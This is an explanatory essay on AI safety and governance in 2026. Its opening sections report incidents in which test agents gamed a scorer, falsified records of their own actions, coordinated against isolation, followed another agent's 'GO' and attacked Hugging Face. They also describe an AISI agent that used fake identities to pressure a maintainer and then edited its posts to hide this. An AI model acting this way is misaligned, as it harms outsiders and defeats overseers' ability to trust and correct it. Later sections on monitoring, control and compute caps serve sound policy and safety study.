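In July 2026, something similar happened without any planted cheat while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and, in most cases, from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had improvised a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model accounted for roughly 95% of these agents and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

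The attack did limited damage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and obtained credentials for its messaging platform. They also copied private test data to a public page. Agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its products or customer data.

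The agents were mostly trying to pass their test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But they expected the scorer to inspect their methods, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. The scorer did not inspect their methods, so they could have submitted their answers on the first day and received full marks.

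This looks much like the behaviour that Højmark and colleagues measured, with agents acting on a false belief about the grader. It is also relevant to the argument about instrumental goals. OpenAI reports that some agents set aside their own tasks to collect access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. They were pursuing a test score, a much smaller goal than the ones philosophers usually imagine.

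The agents showed less attachment to staying switched on. METR describes agents that gave up their own chance of passing, or ended their own runs, to gather information for others. This counts against the view that AI systems want to survive for its own sake, and LeCun could fairly cite it. But it is also consistent with the instrumental argument, because a system that keeps running only as a means to a goal should stop when stopping serves that goal better.

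The reason the agents worked together is less clear. OpenAI believes the habit came from training in which it let agents cooperate. It also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training reinforced it. Some agents may have taken messages from others as instructions. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined in.

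Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were targeting the automatic scorer. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, though all the examples METR found were small, obvious trials. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but the investigators had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The same model had taken part in the attack, and METR was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had misled the investigators.

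OpenAI had run the test without many of the protections used in its public products. It later found that its normal ChatGPT setup could make models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during this kind of test. The public is therefore much less likely to encounter such behaviour than one might infer from the incident. This is less reassuring when a company uses its most capable models internally before adding these protections.

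### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 with that model, and one used GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35.

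In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It used fake identities it had created to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found that no one was harmed as a result, though it admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

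AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' security filters, so they had not escaped from anything. It also had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, AISI had set up the task incorrectly, so that it appeared to have no legitimate solution. But agents sometimes misbehaved even in runs where they had everything they needed, so the setup errors can't be the whole explanation.

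Mythos 5 may have thought the people were fictional. In its incident report, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, and described the evidence so far as mixed. An agent that mistook real people for characters in an exercise made a factual error that better information might correct, whereas one that knew they were real and went ahead has a problem with its aims.

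Newer models don't always behave better. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Anthropic has reported four other incidents, all in security tests built by one outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the open internet. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their users' or developers' intentions, across all the major AI companies.

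So far, the evidence suggests that agents misbehave mostly to complete a task, not to serve a secret purpose. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic as "fairly confident" that this was true of misconduct by an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. A model with a hidden long-term goal would be more dangerous, because it could behave well for years. But people whose systems an agent has attacked may not care much whether it was pursuing its own ends or a test score.

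### How much safety depends on limited ability

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from very low to low, though it said the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating. The assessment covered the period up to 15 July.

A low rating for one generation of models doesn't carry over to the next. A model's aims hardly matter if it can't cause a catastrophe, but that protects people only until developers make models more capable, which they are trying to do. The two OpenAI models that took over AISI's hardest simulated network are one sign of how quickly models are becoming more capable. A judgement about another company's July models is weak evidence about the OpenAI models.

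Greater ability also makes aims harder to check. A more capable model is better at recognising tests, and its work may be too long or complicated for people to review without help from other models. But it can also understand instructions better and serve as a better monitor, so greater ability could help or hurt overall. Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record in Vaid's experiments is a reason to think that alignment training can work, but that record covers one kind of task, where cheating would have gained the model very little.

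### Using AI to do alignment research

If AI capabilities are growing faster than people can study alignment, AI could do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known failures in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to prompts that bypass a model's rules. For each failure, the agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once without making the model much less capable.

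The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise one for the same benchmarks. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't help.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could try again after seeing their scores, while the researchers had only one attempt to produce a method. This hardly matters to a developer that only wants a better method, since being able to make many attempts cheaply is one of the main reasons to use AI. It matters more to anyone who wants to know whether the agents understand alignment better than people do. Also, a model 4.7 times larger than a small open model is still far smaller than a frontier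 model.

Alignment research includes many tasks that no benchmark can score, such as deciding whether the combined evidence shows that a new model is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. The plan could fail because the AI sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a solution. The paper concentrates on a third possibility, in which well-meaning AI produces persuasive research containing mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developer would then release a misaligned model, believing it was safe.

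Present systems give some grounds for that worry. They are weakest on work that experts have to judge, and METR's staff took some time to catch several errors their AI analysts made in the Hugging Face investigation. The agents in Chen Yueh-Han's study succeeded because they had scores to improve. It is much harder to score whether a model would behave the same way if it believed nobody was grading it. Højmark and colleagues' method is one of the few that try, and it needed 36 specially trained versions of each snapshot to test little more than programming.

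## Whether people and institutions could keep control of obedient systems

Aguirre argues that people would probably lose control of AI even if researchers solved alignment and every system reliably did what its developers or users intended. This could happen without any system resisting, because people would approve decisions they didn't understand, at a pace they couldn't follow, under pressure from rivals who had stopped checking.

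### Obedience and benevolence

Nobody can build a system that always obeys and never does harm, because people sometimes give harmful orders. A system that refuses those orders is to that extent outside its owner's control. Aguirre thinks that if the world were full of powerful systems that acted on their own view of what is good for people, it might be pleasant to live in, but people would no longer run it.

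The conflict is real, but an AI system can refuse an order without resisting human control. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd and still step aside when his commander relieves him. Developers can aim for the same combination. Claude refuses some requests, but Anthropic says it trains the model not to undermine human oversight, as Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*.

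Refusals matter more as people rely more on a system. If copies of one model did most of the work of a government department, whoever wrote the model's rules would have something like a veto over the department. Joshua Achiam, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, has a related worry about Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how the model should behave. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes him as saying the constitution may give Claude "a huge amount of authority" to make complex ethical decisions. But with a perfectly obedient model, that authority would go to whoever gave the orders, which isn't obviously safer.

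### Approving advice that people can't check

An obedient system will often advise its boss instead of acting alone. Aguirre expects the advice to be good so often that the boss ends up just clicking "yes".

Clicking "yes" may even be sensible. Suppose an official has to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right 99% of the time, she is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 108 cases, and the AI will be right in 99 of those. She will make 100 mistakes if she always follows her own judgement and 10 if she always follows the AI.

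She could do better still by investigating the 108 disagreements, but she would first have to form her own opinion on all 1,000 questions. She would also need a way to find out who is right, which often doesn't exist in expert work.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well people and models judge proposals for research on AI safety. They had a model write 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs. When they were strongly confident in a judgement after talking, researchers outside the pair agreed with it 68% of the time.

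For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher had a confident and clear preference. They estimate that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about 10 points either way, so most of the models may have done no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models at general agentic tasks.

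A commenter on the LessWrong post of *TASTE* calculates that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and adds that Fable 5 wrote little and apparently couldn't search the web. The researchers and Fable 5 might both do better with more time. Some of the early disagreement may also have arisen only because the proposals were about equally good. Some of the models' faults look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points, and Fable 5 scored 69% when the two proposals answered different questions.

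Even so, the results weaken the hope that experts can simply check what AI produces. These experts were judging short proposals in their own field, and the models can't yet do the judging for them.

### Whether a program could do the checking

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no program could reliably decide whether a superintelligence will do harm. They rely on Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Their argument goes as follows:

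1. Suppose someone has a checker that always correctly decides whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program and input, and write a new program that first runs the old one in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if the old one stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether the old one stops. Turing proved that no procedure can always do this, so the checker can't exist.

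The proof is correct, but it applies to a checker that must handle every possible program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University replied that engineers only need to check the programs they build. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement either, yet mathematicians have proved Pythagoras' theorem.

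Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and they argue that more restricted designs could not handle problems as complex as epidemics and climate change. CSER answers that a system could surpass people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary programs, so its designers could prevent it from running them. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building systems only from operations already proved to be aligned, and ensuring that the systems always stop after a finite number of steps.

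CSER's argument is stronger. The same theorem applies to spreadsheet software, and nobody concludes that spreadsheets are uncontrollable. Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that approximate checks might make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero. Practical difficulties are a much better reason to worry than the theorem. Developers don't build today's models from proven parts, and nobody knows how to define "harms people" exactly or how to look for it in billions of weights.

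### Speed and the law of requisite variety

Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose staff all work 100 times as fast as she does. Between weekly meetings, each employee would do nearly two years' work. By the time she noticed a bad decision, the staff would have done a great deal of work that depended on it.

He supports this with the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. The law is, roughly, that a controller needs as many different responses as there are different disturbances to correct. If the same response to two different disturbances never gives the same outcome, a controller with R responses to D possible disturbances can't reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R.

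For example, suppose the water in a tank is too hot by a whole number of degrees from 1 to 12, and a cooler can remove 1, 5 or 9 degrees. An operator who always picks the best setting will leave the water 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too hot. Any three settings would leave at least four possible temperatures, because 12 divided by 3 is 4. To hit the target every time, she would need 12 settings.

Ashby's law doesn't prove Aguirre's conclusion that a person in charge of a superintelligence would be like a fern in charge of General Motors, even if the company's bylaws said to do what the fern wants. An operator who doesn't mind an error of 3 degrees needs only three settings. She could also install a thermostat to choose among the 12 settings for her, and Ashby himself wrote about amplifying control in this way. Managers similarly direct organisations they don't fully understand by setting goals, letting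 other people handle the details and looking at a few results. An obedient AI system would be very good at amplifying its operator's control in this way.

Still, managers depend on some things that AI could take away. Auditors work at about the same speed as the people they audit, and they don't all make the same mistakes, whereas copies of one model might all make the same ones. Managers can also usually tell whether they got what they asked for, which is easy if the goal is a temperature or a profit but much harder if it is a fair tax system. So the fern comparison is most convincing when people care about details they can't specify in advance.

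Speed alone is simple to remedy, because an obedient system will wait if someone tells it to. Aguirre himself proposes a limit on how fast the most powerful systems may run. But anyone who makes a system wait loses ground to competitors who don't.

### Rivals who delegate more

Suppose two companies start at the same size. One has people review its AI's decisions and grows 15% a year, while the other skips the reviews and grows 20% a year. After ten years the second company will be about 50% larger, and the first will probably have given up its reviews long before then. Armies face the same pressure. According to Mills, Amodei argued in February that democracies might one day need weapons that operate without human control, if their enemies used them first.

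This assumes that reviews cost more than they save. A company won't outgrow its competitors if its unsupervised AI makes a ruinous mistake. Governments can also impose the same rule on every company. For example, airlines must generally put two pilots in the cockpit of a large passenger jet, so none loses business by paying for the second one.

No government can do this for rival countries. Aguirre thinks even a single, perfectly controlled superhuman system would cause a crisis, because other powers would see it as a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy it. He expects the crisis to end with the world in ruins, with several hostile groups each owning such systems, or with one group taking over the others.

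The historical evidence for Aguirre's view is mixed. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, and nobody attacked it to end its monopoly, though Soviet spies stole its bomb designs. But Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. Aguirre's conclusion that competition and human control can't last together is too strong for companies under one government, though it is more plausible for countries that can't check on each other.

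### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 AI companies began to argue publicly about delegating authority to AI. Mills, citing people familiar with internal discussions, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Mills also reported that Amodei said in a February interview that AI should take over decisions on which people's lives or safety depend. But Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions.

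Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei denied that he wants people to surrender their free will and called the suggestion "absurd". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up self-determination or democratic legitimacy. Amodei said an Axios report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stands by the report. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build.

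Amodei's distinction is a good one, but a society could delegate one task after another, each for a good reason, until people had few decisions left. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

Anthropic has already delegated much of its programming to its own AI. It said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Engineers can still decide what to build, and they can test a program without reading all of it. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that people should continue to meaningfully supervise AI that builds new AI, because its abilities might otherwise grow too fast for them to control.

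### How far the law lags behind

People could also lose control because governments act too slowly. The European Union's AI Act, its main law on AI, took more than five years to get from proposal to enforcement against developers of general-purpose AI:

| Date | The AI Act | AI at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | GPT-3 is the best-known language model |
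| November 2022 | Negotiations continue | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | OpenAI releases its first reasoning model a month later |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI begin | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a month earlier |

If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every seven months, as METR originally estimated, it would grow roughly 500-fold in a little over five years. The Commission's proposal had no specific duties for developers of general-purpose AI, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

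Passing a major new law is one of the slowest ways for a government to act. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to halt the service there. OpenAI made changes and restored it about a month later.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can keep control of AI with fairly ordinary methods. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which brought great changes, but gradually and under human direction.

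Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's ability from its power to change the world. People today aren't born cleverer than their distant ancestors, but better tools and institutions have made them far more powerful. AI is another such tool. A very able system would still need money, access and permission to do much, and people could withhold all three. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will ever be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

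Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be slow. Companies have to turn a new method into products, and then workers and organisations have to change how they operate. Factories took around 40 years to benefit much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

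Finally, they argue that people have options between understanding every decision and approving everything blindly, such as auditing a system, monitoring it, limiting its access, or adding an automatic cut-out like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control, which companies have a reason to pay for because a product that nobody can control is a bad product. They also expect that nobody will give a system important responsibilities until it has proved reliable in less important ones.

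Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified the scope of the argument in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that very advanced general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems. Much of the two groups' remaining disagreement is about how soon such AI will arrive.

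Some of the evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In Hong's test, none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for employees, so a model with high benchmark scores still can't substitute for staff. Ordinary controls also sometimes worked. An open-source maintainer rejected the malicious code in AISI's incident, and OpenAI's usual ChatGPT protections could make its models far less likely to break into infrastructure.

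But their argument is much weaker where AI doesn't need permission. An agent that can break into a network can turn ability into power without any institution adopting it, and Hugging Face never chose to adopt the agents that attacked it. OpenAI had a strong commercial interest in controlling those agents, but it ran the test without many of its usual protections. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before also counts against their argument, because a company that uses AI to build better AI doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adapt.

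### Drexler's alternative to a single powerful system

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people could use AI with superhuman abilities without having to control a single superhuman agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes AI as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might design a bridge, another look for weaknesses in the design and a third estimate the cost, while people choose between the results. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligence could, including developing new services. But none would need long-term goals of its own, and services from different developers could check each other's work.

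Aguirre likes this approach because people could read the messages between the parts and make sure that no single part was both very general and superhuman. He points out that the protein model AlphaFold used about 1/100,000 as much training compute as GPT-4. But he admits that such systems may take more work to build and be less powerful than one huge model, so he wants a limit on compute to stop developers from building the huge model instead.

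Without such a limit, developers have mostly trained one general model and used it for nearly everything, so the separate "services" in a large AI system are often copies of the same model with different instructions. These systems still resemble Drexler's in that they split up work, use specialised tools and often communicate in ordinary language.

Keeping the parts separate can be hard. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to work together. Vaid's experiments suggest that bad behavior can also spread between the parts. Drexler's plan therefore needs barriers that the services can't get around. It probably also needs different underlying models, so that a service checking another's work doesn't have the same faults.

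## Legal limits on computing power

Aguirre wants a legal limit on compute partly to stop developers from building one huge model when safer designs take more work. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe also use compute in their AI rules, but so far only to decide which developers have extra duties.

### Why lawmakers count compute

Developers can't be sure what a model can do until they have trained it, and by then it may be too late to contain it. But they can estimate before a training run how much compute it will use. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as the reason for setting limits in FLOP, even though limits on ability would be better in principle.

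Compute is also a rough guide to a model's ability. A model trained on 100 times as much compute as another will nearly always be better if both use the same methods and data, but a smaller model can beat a larger one when its methods or data are better.

The third attraction is that large amounts of compute are hard to hide. An H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, does about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 100,000 of them 12 days at full speed, and longer in practice. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that etch such chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the chips, and a few companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design them. Aguirre compares compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

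### Thresholds already in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), President Biden introduced the first one in an October 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. President Trump later revoked the order.

Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This puts it in the category of models with systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. The European Commission can also put a model in that category for its abilities or impact, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

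California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Neither law limits how much computing power a company may use to train a model. A company may train one with 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in Brussels or San Francisco as long as it carries out the duties that follow. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties by restricting a model's access to the market and fining its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

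The European threshold is already becoming outdated. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, and the figure in the Act was still 10<sup>25</sup> in late July.

### Aguirre's plan

In the 2024 version of his essay, Aguirre proposed actual caps. His example would limit training to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the speed at which anyone runs a model to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second. It would work as follows:

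1. The US government asks every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop new training runs above the cap. It urges other countries to do the same, and warns that it may lift the pause if they don't.
2. Within about a year, companies operating in the United States have to register every run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, with details of the data and tools.
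3. Chipmakers change their hardware and software so that any tightly linked cluster capable of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second needs regular permission from a remote custodian, which might be the chipmaker itself. The chips report how much they have computed and ask to do more.
4. The custodian sends the totals to a US agency, which compares them with the register. A large total without a registered run to explain it would suggest that somebody is cheating.
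5. The United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and set up a United Nations agency. Members restrict chip exports to countries that stay out.
6. The chips report to the UN agency as well, and need its permission to continue. Members agree on limits that have the force of law, and the agency can enforce them by refusing permission.

The cap is voluntary until the last step. Aguirre expects most companies to comply anyway, but the early steps mainly set up ways to check compliance.

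The speed limit is there because people can't supervise a system that thinks much faster than they do. Aguirre estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second to match the speed of human thought, so a limit of 10<sup>16</sup> would hold it to about three times human speed.

His estimate relies on a leaked figure of 560 trillion operations per token, which looks about a thousand times too high. At two operations per parameter, it would imply a model with 280 trillion parameters, whereas Llama 3.1, which he also mentions, has 405 billion. In theory, chips running at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second could produce about 12,000 tokens a second with Llama 3.1. They would be far slower in a single conversation, because they would spend most of their time fetching weights from memory, but they could run many conversations at once. The limit would therefore slow down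 one copy of a model much more than it would limit many copies running together.

### The 2025 revision

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre raised both caps:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| Cap on running speed | 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second |
| Training runs to register | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
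| Clusters that need remote permission | 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second |
| Other restraints | Safety standards below the cap | Strict liability and tiered licences |

In the 2024 plan, the caps were the main barrier to superhuman general-purpose AI. In 2025 Aguirre conceded that a compute cap is too blunt to prevent such systems unless it is quite low, so he relied mostly on liability and licensing to prevent them and kept the caps to stop a runaway advance to superintelligence. The 2025 plan also spares smaller users, because it applies only to clusters of about 1,000 H100s. Under the 2024 plan, a university with ten would have needed a custodian's permission.

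The new speed limit is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, so it would no longer keep AI anywhere near human pace.

The new training cap was higher than any run at the time, but it may not be now. xAI passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with Grok-3 five months after Aguirre proposed that figure as a cap. At the fivefold annual growth measured by Epoch AI, the largest runs would have reached 10<sup>27</sup> around the middle of 2026. A cap is harder to introduce once some runs have exceeded it, because some companies would already own models that nobody else could legally match.

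In the essay's *Appendixes*, Aguirre also gives detailed rules for counting compute. A model's total includes every computation that could have affected it, including the compute used to produce any AI-written training data. The count goes back through earlier models to the point where a person significantly changed the input. Trial models don't count if a person chose to discard them.

That last exemption could be very large, since OpenAI has used far more compute for experiments than for final training runs. If AI systems chose between the trials instead, the trials would presumably count toward the cap, so a company that automated its research would reach it sooner, which may be a useful side effect.

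### How efficiency erodes a cap

A cap limits compute, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. If training a model takes C FLOP today and efficiency improves g-fold a year, training an equally good model in t years will take C/g<sup>t</sup> FLOP. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP now would take about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> in five years (3<sup>5</sup> = 243).

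Threefold is probably too slow. It matches the estimate in *The Price of Progress* (2025), but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of about sixfold, and the best guess of Epoch AI's Anson Ho, which includes post-training, is tenfold. The middle column of this table shows what would happen to a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model at different rates, including both ends of Ho's 80% range:

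| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after five years | Years until it needs only 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 13 |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 5.1 |
| 10-fold | 10<sup>21</sup> | 4 |
| 50-fold | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 2.4 |

At Ho's rate, a single top gaming card from 2022 could in theory do the necessary arithmetic in five weeks, which is hard to believe. The bottom row implies that one H100 could train the model in about five minutes, which is absurd. Ho thinks it "seems crazy" that a tenfold annual gain would imply a millionfold difference between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart. Some of the measured gains also work only in large training runs, so small runs won't get the full benefit. The table is more reliable for the next year or two than for the next five.

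Even a year or two is a serious problem for a fixed cap. Developers who stay at the cap also benefit from better methods, so after a year of tenfold progress, a legal run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would produce a model that would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> a year earlier. Aguirre mentions in his footnotes a gain of 2.5-fold a year in image recognition. He wrote that if the same were true of the most capable systems, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". Nearly all current central estimates are higher than 2.5-fold a year.

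### Other ways round a cap

California's law and Aguirre's plan both count the compute used for reinforcement learning, so developers can't avoid the limit by moving work into post-training. But they may gain more capability per FLOP there, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, Ho and Arden Berg found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. MIRI therefore proposes a separate, lower limit for post-training, which would also apply to existing models.

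A threshold based on training doesn't count the computation a model uses to answer a question. A speed limit helps only partly, because a slow system can still work on a problem for months. Aguirre's 2025 version therefore applies the 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP cap to all the computation that goes into an output, including training. If a company used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train a system and then ran it on one problem at the maximum permitted speed, it would have to stop after 58 days. Enforcing this would require tracking which calculations contributed to which answer, which is much harder than adding up the computation used in a training run.

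**Copying a stronger model.** In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took about 3% of the compute. Aguirre's rules count the teacher's compute toward the student's total. If the teacher took 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the student 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the total of 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> would exceed the cap. But an outsider can collect a model's answers through an ordinary account and claim that people wrote them. The chips could be used to prove which data the outsider trained on, but not where that data came from.

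**Many small systems.** Aguirre admits that enough well-made networks, correctly connected, might together be superhuman even if each were below the cap. He expects such a system to be easier to manage than one giant network, provided its designers make it easy to monitor. The Hugging Face incident suggests that this condition may be hard to meet, because the agents worked together when OpenAI had meant to keep most of them apart. The 2025 speed limit applies to connected networks as a whole, but a regulator might not realise that agents running in several companies' data centres were working together.

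### What AI chips can already do

Aguirre's plan depends on chips that report their activity and stop on command. Similar features exist in other products. Most phones accept only approved software, and their owners can lock them remotely after a theft. Intel and IBM sell server hardware with extra capacity that customers can pay to unlock.

Companies and governments have so far focused on tracking where AI chips are, because the United States wants to stop them from being smuggled to China. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips and works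 partly by timing signals.

The timing method relies on the speed of light. A chip that answers a message within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres away, and a secret key stored inside it proves that no other chip sent the answer. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer. Delays in real networks limit the method's accuracy to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by the research centre CSET reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai. Nvidia has not given a start date.

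Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it isn't law yet. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called such tracking "potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Congressman Bill Foster that they could track the company's chips, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (Newsroom America, 2026). Foster supports the bill and has no written record of what they said, but Nvidia's new policy makes his account easier to believe.

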